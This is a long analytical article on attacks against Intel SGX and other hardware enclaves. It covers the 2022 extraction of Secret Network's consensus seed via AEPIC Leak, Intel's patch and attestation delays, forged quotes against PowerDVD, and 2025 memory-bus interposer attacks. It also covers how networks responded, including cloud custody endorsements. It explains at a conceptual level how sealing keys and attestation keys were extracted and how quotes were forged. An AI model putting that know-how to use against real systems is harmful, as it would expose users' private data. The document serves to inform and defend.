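SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers' website about the attack, divides it into two phases. In the first, "Prepare", the attacker buys a vulnerable machine and registers it by following the network's ordinary instructions. The network sends the seed, and the enclave seals it to the disk. This takes no expertise, and an honest operator with a vulnerable processor would have unknowingly done the same.

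In the second phase, "Exploit", the attacker extracts the seed from the sealed copy. This is difficult, but the attacker can do it at any time without contacting the network. Whenever the enclave starts, it loads the sealing key into the processor to unseal the seed. The researchers used ÆPIC Leak to capture fragments of this key while it was in use. The encryption method expands its key into a series of related keys, so they could calculate the missing parts from the fragments and decrypt the sealed copy.

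The researchers began as two separate teams. One applied ÆPIC Leak directly to Secret Network, and the other used its own tool, then unpublished, for running enclave programs outside SGX. They concluded that any motivated security expert would eventually have managed the second phase. This may somewhat overestimate other experts, since the group included several specialists in attacks on SGX, but code for exploiting ÆPIC Leak was publicly available.

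The researchers used the seed to decrypt a payment they had made on the live network. They also created a token with a hidden image and recovered the image from outside the enclave. On the live network they decrypted only their own transactions, with the consent of everyone involved, and they consulted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They set up a public website that decrypted any transaction on the test network, where nothing has real value. The same method could have revealed every balance and transfer of the live network's private tokens, including private versions of ether and of the dollar-backed USDC.

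They also extracted their server's attestation key. They suspected that an attacker with such a key could skip the enclave by signing a false quote for an ordinary program, so that the network would send it the seed. In 2025 researchers forged an enclave this way on Secret Network's test network, and Secret Network acknowledged it.

### From the report to Intel to the end of the exposure

| Date | Event |
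|---|---|
| December 2021 | Borrello and colleagues report ÆPIC Leak to Intel, on the 5th according to SGX.Fail and on the 8th according to their own paper |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public and Intel releases an update for the processors |
| 1–3 October 2022 | van Schaik and colleagues confirm that the flaw affects Secret Network and notify SCRT Labs |
| 4 October 2022 | SCRT Labs blocks all new registrations |
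| 2 November 2022 | A network upgrade shuts out vulnerable machines |
| 29 November 2022 | SCRT Labs and the researchers make the case public |

The researchers say they began the disclosure on October 1, while SCRT Labs says it heard on October 3. SGX.Fail mostly dates the block on registrations to October 4 but in one place gives October 5. By either account, SCRT Labs acted within a few days.

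By 4 October, the flaw had been public for 56 days, during which anyone could read how it worked, buy an affected machine, and receive the seed. An update was available, but Intel's attestation service still accepted machines that hadn't installed it, because Intel had scheduled the cut-off for months later. The researchers' server passed attestation while its processor was still running the vulnerable software.

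SGX.Fail calls these eight weeks the most critical period, but the seed was at risk at other times too. Any vulnerable machine that had joined before August held a sealed copy of the seed, and its owner could have learned about the flaw afterwards. Borrello and colleagues had reported the flaw to Intel eight months before it became public, and someone else could have found it independently.

Blocking registrations ended only the first phase of the attack. SCRT Labs says the November upgrade ejected the vulnerable nodes and deleted their secrets. This should have worked on operators who ran the official software. But the sealed seed is a file on the operator's disk, and an attacker who copied it before the upgrade and didn't update the processor could still complete the attack today.

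### How the researchers proved that they had held the key

The researchers needed to prove that they had broken the live network, preferably without publishing the key or anyone's private data. They used the network's private input/output key, the 6 in the example above, to sign a short message, and they published the signed message. That key was supposed to exist only inside enclaves. Anyone can check the digital signature against the matching public key, the 8, and nobody could have produced it without the private key.

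SGX.Fail explains how to get the real public key from Secret Network's software, so readers can check that the researchers didn't make up a key pair and present its public half as the network's. The real key is part of the attestation report that the first node published when the chain launched.

The signature proves that the researchers held the private input/output key at some point, which was enough to decrypt every confidential message. It doesn't strictly prove that they had the seed from which that key is derived, because they could in theory have obtained only the key. Their account of how they decrypted the sealed file and recovered the hidden image makes that unlikely.

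The signature also can't prove that the key is gone. The researchers say they destroyed all their key material for the live network after signing. There is no reason to doubt them, but users have only their word for it. The signature also doesn't show whether anyone else took the key. A thief would have had no reason to sign anything, and the researchers' own server would have looked like any other new node if they hadn't disclosed what they did.

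### Whether anyone else took the seed

SCRT Labs reported its own findings in a notice (Secret Network, 2022). Each node's registration records its hardware type on the blockchain, so the company could look for affected machines. It found that they made up less than 5% of all nodes that had ever joined successfully. About 20 had joined since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own. SCRT Labs could connect nearly all the others to known operators that it regarded as harmless and that used similar hardware. It said it was "confident that no data leakage has occurred".

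The researchers disagreed. According to SGX.Fail, nobody can know whether someone had carried out the attack before, and users should assume that their past transactions are no longer guaranteed to be private. Blockworks' *Secret Network Crypto Transactions Not So Secret After All* quotes members of the research team as saying, more bluntly, that all past transactions "are compromised".

The registration records are good evidence of how many vulnerable machines joined in the normal way. Both sides accept them, and SGX.Fail gives a similar figure of 4%, which also comes from Secret Network's developers. But the percentage is a poor measure of the risk, because a single machine was enough to expose every user. SCRT Labs' identification of most of the operators is more useful, because it makes it less likely that a stranger set up one of the 20 machines to steal the seed. A known operator could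 still have done so, or one of the few unidentified machines could have belonged to an attacker.

The records also exclude anyone who avoided registering. An operator who already ran a node on a safe machine could have made its enclave send the seed directly to a second, vulnerable machine. The second machine would still have needed an attestation from Intel before 4 October, but neither machine would have had to post anything on the blockchain. SCRT Labs called offline attacks theoretically possible but "not plausible", without explaining why. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have had good reason to choose this route, which required little beyond what the rest of the attack already did.

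Intel's records might have helped to settle this. The hidden second machine's request would have gone through Intel's server, so it would have been suspicious if Intel had received more requests from vulnerable processors than there were registrations on the blockchain. The comparison would have been rough, because some operators must have tried more than once, and Intel's group signatures show the type of processor but not the individual machine. Neither side says it made this comparison.

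SCRT Labs also said that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody had exploited the flaw maliciously. That is a reasonable statement, but the absence of known victims is weak evidence. Borrello and colleagues warn that exploiting the flaw might leave no trace in ordinary logs, and an attacker can decrypt copies of the blockchain at home without anyone noticing. Suppose someone initially puts the chance of a theft at 1 in 10 and thinks that a thief would have remained undetected nine times out of ten. After hearing that there are no known victims, they should still put the chance at

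(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) = 1 in 11.

The researchers carried out the attack with modest hardware and a fee of less than a dollar, so users can't rely on the Graypaper's suggestion that such attacks mostly stay in research labs. Their success doesn't show that anyone else carried out the attack. The potential gains were also moderate, since all SCRT tokens together were worth about $150 million and an attacker couldn't simply take them.

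Both sides therefore went beyond their evidence in their strongest statements. SCRT Labs had grounds to say it had found no malicious attack, but not to be confident that no data had leaked. The seed itself had certainly leaked, if only to researchers who used it responsibly. The researchers had shown that past transactions were exposed, but not that anyone had read them. In their paper, they say more carefully that users "should" assume the data is compromised.

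The researchers' position is the better advice for users. The encrypted records can't be withdrawn from the blockchain, a prepared machine stays useful over time, and a new seed protects only what the network encrypts with it afterwards. Someone who made a harmless payment in 2021 can reasonably accept a small chance that a stranger has read it, but a count of registered machines isn't enough assurance for a user whose safety depended on keeping such a payment secret.

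## Patching, locking out and changing keys after a break

Intel's fix for ÆPIC Leak couldn't protect Secret Network while attestation still accepted unpatched machines. To recover from a break, an enclave system has to get the fix onto honest machines, reject any that remain unpatched, and replace any secrets that may have leaked.

### How a machine proves that it has the fix

Intel fixes many SGX flaws with new microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. Each security update has a version number, and the processor derives its SGX keys partly from that number. Van Schaik and colleagues explain that a processor can derive keys for its current version and earlier ones, but not later ones.

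Suppose version 7 has a flaw and version 8 fixes it. An attacker who has extracted a machine's version 7 keys can't use them to compute its version 8 keys. A machine with the update can derive the new keys, so it can prove it has the fix. It can still derive the old keys, which it needs to open files it sealed before the update.

TCB recovery, Intel's process for restoring trust, builds on this:

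1. Intel releases the microcode with a higher version number.
2. Computer makers test it on each of their products and put it into a BIOS update. The BIOS is the software that starts a machine before the operating system loads.
3. The owner installs the BIOS update and restarts the machine, which then derives the new keys.
4. Intel changes the data behind attestation, so that machines with the old version come back as out of date.
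5. The developers of each enclave system decide whether to refuse those machines.

An operating system can load microcode too, and usually gets it sooner. But on the older form of SGX, the processor has already derived its keys by then, so attestation still reports the machine as out of date even after the microcode fixes the vulnerability.

Intel has since added a way around this for newer SGX machines. The operating system loads the microcode, shuts down every enclave, runs an instruction that raises the version number, and starts the enclaves again. This method doesn't work for every flaw. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists one fix from August 2025 that still needs a new BIOS on several generations of server chips.

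### How long computer makers took

Van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and searched them for fixes to six SGX flaws that became public between 2018 and 2020. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were the first to fix one of the flaws on a particular product.

HP was the fastest manufacturer, taking a median of 25 days to fix a flaw after its disclosure. Lenovo was the slowest at 125 days, and the median manufacturer took 52. Microsoft released its own updates for three of the six flaws within a week and for the other three after 50 to 83 days.

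These figures probably make the manufacturers look better than they should, because they leave out products that never got a fix and measure when an update became available, not when anyone installed it. But manufacturers sometimes delete old updates, which could make a fix look later than it was.

### Why attestation accepted vulnerable machines in 2022

Intel disclosed ÆPIC Leak on 9 August 2022 and planned to start rejecting unpatched machines by 7 March 2023, 210 days later. That delay is four times the survey's median. After van Schaik and colleagues reported their attack on Secret Network, Intel moved the date up to 29 November 2022 for some machines, but not until January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

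Intel had also postponed enforcement of the previous round of updates, moving it from July 2022 to as late as April 2023. In a notice by Sahira_Intel, *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date*, the company attributed the delay to feedback from partners and technical problems on some products.

Intel reasonably argues that without such grace periods, large numbers of users could be cut off before they had a chance to update. But Intel's server applied the same grace period to every customer. Some software companies wanted a long delay and others wanted none, and Intel chose a date that suited most of them. Secret Network could make its operators patch within weeks, but it was on the same schedule as companies selling software to the general public.

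Under the newer, certificate-based scheme, clients check quotes themselves and can choose how strict to be. They can ask Intel for "early" data, which reflects a new flaw from the day of disclosure, or "standard" data, the default, which lags behind. *Act now* (Beekman, 2025) reports that this lag has grown from at most six weeks in the past to six months for the recovery of March 2024 and twelve months for that of November 2024. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells attestation software, but Intel's own schedule is consistent with his account. Intel disclosed a set of TDX flaws on 10 February 2026, and the standard data will not reflect them until 10 February 2027. As of December 2026, a client using the default data therefore still accepts TDX machines without those fixes.

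A host can give a client the older set of data even when the client asks for the early set, and both carry a valid Intel signature. Until April 2025, according to Beekman, a client that checked only the signature couldn't tell them apart. Intel now publishes signed serial numbers for the data, and a careful client checks that the number is recent.

TCB recovery also can't help with physical attacks that work on fully patched machines. Intel can respond to these only by revoking individual keys it knows have leaked. It did this in November 2025 with a key that researchers were using to run a public quote-forging bot, and warned that a client with an old copy of the revocation list would still accept the forgeries.

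### PowerDVD and the cost of refusing customers

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. It kept the discs' decryption keys in an SGX enclave to hide them from the PC's owner. PowerDVD accepted machines that attestation reported as out of date. Many of its customers would not have known how to install a BIOS update, and buying a newer PC wouldn't have helped because Intel had dropped SGX from its newer consumer chips.

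Van Schaik and colleagues took a laptop processor that lacked the fix for Foreshadow, a flaw public since 2018, and extracted its attestation keys. They then ran CyberLink's key-download program outside SGX and signed a false quote for it. CyberLink's server accepted the quote and sent genuine disc keys. The researchers used these to play an unmodified disc in VLC, a free video player, on a Linux machine without SGX.

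SGX.Fail presented this as a dilemma between security and usability, and expected CyberLink to keep accepting unpatched machines. CyberLink also had a financial incentive to do so, because it would have lost sales by refusing old PCs, while the film studios would bear most of the loss from copied discs. A company that runs a mediator can have the same incentive if it earns money from every party it admits and the data at risk belongs to somebody else.

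The researchers recommended dividing CyberLink's customers into small groups with different keys rather than refusing the old machines. CyberLink could then tell from a pirated film which group's key had leaked, and revoke that key for future discs.

### What Secret Network did, in order

On 4 October 2022, SCRT Labs froze registration by revoking the access key that new nodes needed to get a report from Intel's attestation service. This blocked every new machine, whether or not it was vulnerable. SCRT Labs could act quickly because it controlled the key. The freeze didn't affect machines that already had a report, which might still have been able to receive the seed.

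On 2 November 2022, an upgrade to Secret Network ejected vulnerable nodes, which had to fix every known flaw before they could return. The upgrade also introduced an allow-list that admitted only nodes in safe groups. A number in each node's attestation report identifies its group, which corresponds to a type of processor and a microcode version. Intel doesn't publish what the numbers mean, so SCRT Labs had to work that out with Intel and the researchers.

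In November 2022, Secret Network limited new nodes to server-class machines. This left fewer processor designs to worry about, although the researchers' own machine had been sold as a server.

Intel's recovery on 29 November introduced new attestation results, one of which the startup check in Secret Network's software did not recognise. According to Secret Network's release notes, operators could restart their nodes only with a special version that bypassed the check.

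Secret Network had no practical way to change its seed in 2022. SCRT Labs planned seed rotation for one upgrade, postponed it, and delivered it in version 1.7 on 1 March 2023. Until then, the enclaves kept encrypting with the exposed seed, for almost five months after the researchers' report and three months after the public announcement.

According to Secret Network, each node sent an attestation report to a server run by SCRT Labs to get the new seed. The server replied with a random number, which the node put into a fresh report to prove that Intel would still attest to the node. The server then sent the seed. An enclave had generated the original seed, but for the new one users also had to trust SCRT Labs' server.

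The upgrade then caused restarted nodes to crash. Its new encryption scheme mixed a counter into every stored value so that equal values would look different once encrypted. The counter was supposed to reset with each block but didn't. A restarted node began counting from zero, so its ciphertext differed from that of the other nodes, and it crashed because nodes must agree on the encrypted database. Within a day, operators approved an emergency fix, scheduled for 4 March (Secret Network, 2023).

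When Downfall, another Intel flaw that could leak enclave keys, became public in August 2023, SCRT Labs froze registration again. This time it didn't wait for Intel, whose own deadline was 19 September. Under Secret Network's proposal, an upgrade planned for 14 August would admit only patched machines and give existing nodes until 21 August to install the fix. This closed most of the gap that had hurt the network in 2022. Somebody still had to start the freeze by hand, although SGX.Fail had suggested making it automatic.

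In September 2025, Secret Network changed the seed again, shortly before researchers published a physical attack on SGX. It calls the change a precaution and says it had no evidence of a theft. It says the change came with version 1.22, but its *Testnet Upgraded to v1.21* had already announced an "actual change of the Network Key" for version 1.21, which was due on the live network on 11 September. The seed may therefore have changed once or twice. Version 1.22 also stopped admitting new nodes and limited the network to a list of known machines.

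SCRT Labs later set out to ban processors that Intel no longer supports. Intel may not check such chips for new flaws, so a clean attestation result from one is weak evidence that it is secure.

Most of these measures depended on SCRT Labs, which held the access key, ran the seed server and wrote the upgrades. In 2026 it announced that it would stop supporting the network on 1 September (Secret Network's *Signaling Proposal* gives the date). A community group prepared an upgrade to keep the network going, and it will need to be able to carry out measures like these at short notice when the next flaw appears.

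### What a new seed protects

Suppose Alice makes three private payments, one in each of the periods marked here:

```
Sept 2020                 Aug-Oct 2022            1 March 2023
|                         |                       |
|---------------- original seed ------------------|---- second seed --->
        payment 1         seed exposed  payment 2      payment 3
        (2021)                          (Jan 2023)     (June 2023)
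```

What a thief can read depends on when the theft takes place:

| | Thief who took the original seed in 2022 | Thief who breaks into a node in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment 1 | Readable | Readable |
| Payment 2 | Readable | Readable |
| Payment 3 | Protected | Readable |

Rotation protects only payment 3, and only from the earlier thief, who already has the key to the first two.

The later thief gets everything because the 2023 rotation left the original seed in use. Contract data that nobody had rewritten since the upgrade was still encrypted with that seed, so every node, including new ones, received both seeds. If Bob's balance hadn't changed since February 2023, even the earlier thief could still read it.

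SCRT Labs planned a second stage in which the enclaves would decrypt all stored data and re-encrypt it with a new seed. This would hide Bob's current balance in the new database from anyone who had only the old seed. The old seed would still decrypt old copies of the database and the messages recorded in old blocks.

### Limiting what one key can open

Van Schaik and colleagues advise developers to use several separate keys instead of one master key. Phala, a network that rents out computing power in enclaves, said it already did. Two days after the Secret Network case became public, Zhou (2022), in *Technical Analysis of why Phala will not be affected*, set out its hierarchy:

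- A small group of nodes called gatekeepers holds the master key.
- The gatekeepers derive a different key for each cluster of ordinary nodes, and give it only to that cluster.
- The nodes in a cluster derive a different key for each contract.

A cluster's key doesn't reveal the master key, just as the keys derived from Secret Network's seed don't reveal the seed. If 1,000 contracts were spread evenly over 20 clusters, an attacker who broke into an ordinary node could read 50 of them, compared with all 1,000 on Secret Network.

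Zhou, who was Phala's lead researcher, acknowledges that a leaked master key would expose all historical data, and that each gatekeeper had a complete copy of the key. Phala's protection therefore depended on having few gatekeepers and keeping them patched. Phala could replace the master key, but with the same limits as Secret Network's rotation. The design was also largely untested, because Phala had not yet released private contracts on its live network. In 2025 the researchers behind the physical attack demonstrated it on Phala too.

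Short-lived keys limit the damage from a break to the period when the stolen key was in use. In the small-number example from the previous section, the enclaves' private number was always 6. If they picked a new number every day and deleted the old one, a thief who broke in on Friday could not read Thursday's messages. *SGX WireTap and Battering RAM*, by the security company Hacken, reports that Oasis says it changes its transaction keys this way every epoch, a fixed period on its blockchain, and keeps a blacklist of processors.

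The method works only if the enclaves delete the old keys and can't derive them again from a master key. It also suits messages better than balances, because an enclave can delete the key to a payment message once it has processed the payment, but it has to be able to read Alice's balance for as long as she has an account.

In January 2026, SCRT Labs also considered splitting the seed so that no node's sealed file contained all of it. An attacker who copied one file, as the researchers did in 2022, would then have only part of the seed. Secret Network (2026) cautioned that this would not fully protect the seed from physical attacks.

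Signal can recover most easily because it doesn't need to keep address books. If it learns of a flaw, it can stop the service, install the fix and start again with new keys. A mediator that settles a single deal could recover the same way if the parties don't need it to keep any data afterwards.

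## Physical attacks and the return to approved operators

The repairs in the previous section depend on a fully updated machine being safe. In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that work even on fully updated machines. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records or redirects the traffic between them. Intel can't fix the weakness with an update and AMD doesn't plan to, so the companies behind enclave networks have gone back to deciding whose machines to admit.

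### Why the same data looks the same in memory

Current server chips encrypt each piece of an enclave's memory as

C = E(K, a, m),

where K is the encryption key, a is the address in memory, and m is the data. Without the changing value that the older SGX mixed in, writing the same data to the same address twice gives the same ciphertext C.

Suppose a mediator asks four bidders for a yes or no and writes each answer to the same address. Someone recording the memory traffic sees the ciphertexts 7F, 7F, C2 and 7F, and learns that the third bidder disagreed with the rest. If they are the first bidder and said yes, they know everyone's answer. With the older SGX, all four ciphertexts would differ, and the recording would show only that the program had written four times.

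An attacker can do this with any data that has few possible values, by building a dictionary that matches each ciphertext to the value it encrypts. A random 256-bit key has too many possible values for this, but a program that signs with the key uses it a few bits at a time, and each group of bits determines which of a few stored values the program reads next. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *Poster*, their summary of the TEE.fail attack, that they recovered an Intel attestation key this way from a single signature.

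Oblivious algorithms like Signal's don't prevent this leak either, because they don't hide whether the contents repeat. Chuang and colleagues also recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, even though its developers wrote the signing code to take the same steps for every key.

Intel gave up the changing value to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. To keep it, the processor would have to track a counter for every 64-byte line of memory and check that the host hadn't put back an old line together with its old counter. It could do this by protecting the counters with further counters, up to a last one inside the chip. If each block of counters covers eight blocks below it, 512 megabytes need 8 levels and a terabyte needs 12, and the processor may have to check several levels for a single read. TechRadar also attributes the choice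 of deterministic encryption to the difficulty of scaling the alternatives to large memories.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Lee, Jung and colleagues had already recorded an enclave's memory traffic in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. The processor sends addresses to memory unencrypted, which let them work out which data the enclave was accessing. Chuang and colleagues estimated that earlier set-ups cost around $170,000, which made such attacks easy to dismiss as a laboratory exercise. They built their own for less than $1,000 by using second-hand parts.

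| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September 2025 | September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Target | SGX | SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Time | Under 45 minutes | No figure | About 15 minutes |
| Result | A key for signing SGX quotes | Access to protected memory | A key for forging SGX and TDX quotes, and keys from inside AMD virtual machines |

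SEV-SNP is AMD's counterpart to TDX. The times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. A report quoted by Schneier on Security describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, so the two figures may cover different parts of the attack. Neither is likely to include the time needed to get into the building. The attacker also has to control the machine's operating system, but a dishonest operator already does.

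WireTap and TEE.fail come from largely the same group of researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. In both attacks, the interposer only records memory traffic. With WireTap, the researchers forged SGX quotes that Intel's verification software accepted. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 memory, and therefore to TDX. In that attack, the researchers obtained the provisioning certification key, which Intel certifies for each machine. With it they could certify their own attestation keys and sign a quote for any program, on any computer, without an enclave. One of their forged TDX quotes contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest rating, UpToDate.

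Battering RAM, from the Belgian university KU Leuven, interferes with the memory traffic. The same team's earlier attack, BadRAM, used $10 of equipment against AMD's enclaves, according to SecurityWeek. KU Leuven says that Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes. Battering RAM's interposer passes the machine's startup check because it behaves normally until the attacker switches it on. It then makes two addresses lead to the same memory. The processor guards memory by address, so a host that can't use the first address can reach the same data through the second. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attacker can also corrupt the encrypted memory or put back an earlier version of it. If the enclave is a mediator, the host could use this to undo a bid or restore a balance that someone has already spent.

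### What the researchers did to Secret Network and BuilderNet

The WireTap researchers used a forged quote to register a fake enclave on Secret Network's test network and received the consensus seed. This confirmed the 2022 team's suspicion about stolen attestation keys. Secret Network says the researchers assured it that they had taken nothing from the live network. The researchers also attacked three other blockchain networks, Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE.

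In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues recorded a node's memory traffic to get Secret Network's master key, and extracted a private key belonging to Secret Network's own enclave. They could have forged a quote again instead. The extracted key appears to be the one that decrypts the node's copy of the seed on the blockchain.

The second route doesn't involve Intel's attestation software. After WireTap, Secret Network said it was looking into hardening the Intel enclaves that sign quotes, which it called complex and high-risk work. Even if that succeeded, the master key would remain exposed to anyone who could attach an interposer to a working node.

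The researchers also attacked a BuilderNet node that they ran in a laboratory. They showed that a malicious operator could extract the node's configuration secrets and front-run users' orders undetected. In other tests, they ran programs outside any enclave that still passed attestation, including with a borrowed attestation for an NVIDIA graphics processor.

Smart contracts that check quotes have the same weakness. On a test network, TEE.fail got a forged quote past the contracts of Automata, whose quote-checking code is on 11 live blockchains. Some projects that use these contracts add their own checks, such as a list of permitted network addresses, but a project that relies only on the quote can't detect the forgery.

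### Why Intel and AMD won't treat this as a flaw

On the day TEE.fail was published, Intel said the attack didn't change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It had said the same about WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same view of SEV-SNP and announces no mitigations. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update can't change how its current chips encrypt memory, so there is no patched version for attestation to require. A vulnerable machine can therefore keep the highest rating for as long as Intel supports it.

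The chip makers claim some protection against physical attacks. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud* that memory encryption is supposed to stop someone who removes a memory module from reading it elsewhere. The chip makers don't claim to protect against people who tamper with a running machine.

This is a defensible limit for a product that companies use in guarded data centres. It suits blockchain networks badly because many adopted enclaves so that strangers could run the machines. The chip makers' goals have also changed. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, has discussed how early SGX users could often avoid placing much trust in the cloud provider. Large encrypted memory made enclaves practical for cloud customers, but it also made them depend partly on the data centre's physical security.

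Sakurai considers it unrealistic in 2026 to wait for better hardware. Flashbots helped launch the Trustless TEE Initiative, which aims to build openly designed chips that resist physical attacks, but the project's signing chip alone is a four-year programme.

### How the two networks replied

Flashbots replied that the attacks did not apply to BuilderNet's live system. It made three points:

- The researchers had attacked a laboratory machine, and nobody had broken a production node.
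- BuilderNet admitted only approved operators, who had to use approved cloud providers, so an operator could not physically reach its own machine.
- A forged quote would not have been enough to join, because BuilderNet also checked each node's network address against a list.

All three points are fair, but they address a narrower claim than the one the researchers made. Chuang and colleagues had shown that a TDX quote doesn't protect users from an operator with physical access to the machine. Flashbots agreed and relied on the cloud companies for that protection. Its users' protection therefore depended on both the enclave and a list of acceptable hosts, and users could check only the enclave from a quote.

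Secret Network had to change more, because it had let strangers register nodes. Version 1.22 had already closed the network to all but a list of trusted machines. Secret Network planned to reopen in version 1.23 under its present rules, which admit Azure machines automatically because Microsoft signs a statement that they are in one of its data centres.

Secret Network initially said the problem affected only third-generation Xeon chips. Four weeks later, TEE.fail extended it to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6. The trusted list still worked because it doesn't depend on the type of processor, whereas Secret Network's 2022 exclusion of vulnerable processor types required knowing which ones were vulnerable.

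In its reply to TEE.fail, Secret Network told users that their data and funds were not at risk and that they didn't need to do anything. One reason it gave was that physical access is practically impossible in a certified data centre. But that argument concerns the servers it runs itself for two of its other products. The blockchain's trusted list includes the validators, and a listed operator may still have physical access to its machine. A validator with such access could in principle extract the seed the way Chuang and colleagues did. The list makes this less likely, since the operators are known and have something to lose.

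*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by a Ritual employee, found that every other network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could run a node or began to do so. The WireTap paper had recommended this restriction.

### Why more operators help correctness but hurt secrecy

The earlier example of 100 operators is one case of a general formula. If n operators each hold a full copy of a secret and each loses it with probability p, independently of the others, all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that it leaks is therefore

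1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

The same operators help with correctness, because a single honest one can expose a false result. A false result goes unnoticed only if an attacker controls all n operators, which has probability pⁿ.

| Operators | Secret leaks | False result goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
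| 50 | 39% | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ |

The tiny numbers on the right shouldn't be taken literally, since they too assume that operators fail independently.

A network can make a leak less likely by reducing n or p. Cutting 50 operators to 10 lowers the risk from 39% to 9.6%. Keeping all 50 but moving them to guarded buildings lowers it to 4.9%, if the move reduces p to 0.1%. A list of trusted operators mainly reduces n, and a requirement to use approved clouds reduces p.

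Moving every node to the same cloud would let one dishonest or hacked provider read the secret and falsify every node's result. Spreading the nodes over three providers protects the results, but any of the three could then leak the secret. If each provider has a 1% chance of being compromised, the first two rows of the table apply to providers instead of operators. The same applies to countries if a government might force a provider to cooperate.

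The conflict disappears if no operator has the whole secret. Suppose three operators each hold a share and any two shares reveal it. With p = 1%, the chance of a leak is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.03%,

compared with 3% for three full copies. But the operators then have to compute on data that none of them can read, by exchanging messages at every stage. This makes the system slower and increases network traffic, especially if the operators are far apart.

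### Proving who holds the machine

Someone has to maintain BuilderNet's list of network addresses and Secret Network's list of machines. A custody endorsement would let a client check for itself that a machine belongs to, say, a particular cloud company. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* calls any cryptographic proof of this kind "Proof of Cloud".

An endorsement can stop forged quotes even after an attacker has extracted a machine's keys. Suppose a cloud company has endorsed machines 101 to 199, and an attacker has extracted the key of machine 500 in a basement. Intel's certificate ties that key to machine 500, so every quote signed with it can be traced to a machine the company hasn't endorsed. The attacker would need the key of an endorsed machine, whereas without the endorsement a key from any genuine machine would work.

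In the simplest of the main proposals, **Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE)**, the owner signs a certificate for the machine's unique identifier. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies the format. Under this specification, each client decides whose signatures to trust, and one company may sign on behalf of another, so a careful client has to check both names.

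The format has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. Their example endorsement runs from 2 June 2026 to 2 June 2031. If a thief stole the endorsed server in June 2027, its quotes could pass as endorsed for four more years unless the client had another way to learn of the theft. A factory reset gives the server a new identifier and makes old endorsements useless, which helps when a company sells a machine. But a thief would not reset the server, and a dishonest data centre could hand over a machine without resetting it. Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets the owner publish a list of revoked machines.

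**Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA)**, the design by Rezabek and colleagues, also covers the software around the enclave. It uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that records which software a server started with. In the stricter version, for customers who rent a whole server:

1. The server starts, and the TPM records its firmware, operating system and hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.
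2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only if those records match an approved state. The cloud provider vouches for the TPM.
3. The enclave puts a hash of the TPM's public key into its own quote.
4. The client asks both the enclave and the TPM for a signed answer to a fresh random number, and checks that the two belong together.

The client learns which provider has the machine and that the host is running approved software, which matters because a host can attack an enclave through software without touching the hardware. But this only works if the provider gives customers access to the TPM, and many don't. It is also slower than TEE Anchor's extra check. Sakurai cites about 550 milliseconds for a signature from a physical TPM, roughly a hundred times as long, and points out that TPMs have had security flaws of their own.

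Secret Network, Phala, Oasis and others founded the Proof of Cloud Alliance after the attacks to build a public register that matches processors to the buildings they are in. It doesn't need the owner to sign anything. zkVerify (2025), a company that joined later, says several members check and sign each entry, so no member can change the register alone. In the first half of 2026, only the most basic level worked, in which people confirm that a provider has a particular machine. This takes a lot of effort for each processor.

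| | Who vouches for the machine | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| POE | Its owner, or a company acting for the owner | Tools available, format still a draft |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | Open-source prototype for Intel, AMD and Arm |
| DCEA | The cloud provider, through the TPM | Prototype on Google Cloud |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several members together | Early register that relies on human witnesses |

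POE seems the most likely to spread, since Intel distributes it with its standard attestation software. Benny_Intel writes in *Platform Ownership Endorsements* that the first version of the tool could only read a machine's identifiers. By July 2026 there were tools for both signing and checking endorsements, according to Bronk and colleagues. For now the endorsement is sent separately from the quote, so each network has to arrange how clients get the endorsement.

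Azure already signs a statement for its enclave machines, and AMD lets registered cloud providers use a special attestation key that identifies them. Amazon signs attestations for its Nitro enclaves, but the enclaves don't encrypt memory, so they offer no protection from an Amazon insider with physical access. When the Ritual author wrote, Google signed no such statement for ordinary TDX machines. In July 2026 the certificate company DigiCert announced that it was working with Google Cloud on independent checks of its enclave systems (SecurityWorldMarket, *Digicert & Google bring PKI principles to the cloud*, 2026).

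### Does this just mean trusting the cloud companies?

A commenter on the Ritual author's essay thought it contradicted itself. The first half explained why enclaves can't be trusted with high-value secrets, especially if the attacker might be a government, and the second half recommended relying on a few cloud companies. The commenter asked whether the real message was that enclaves don't work and everyone should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

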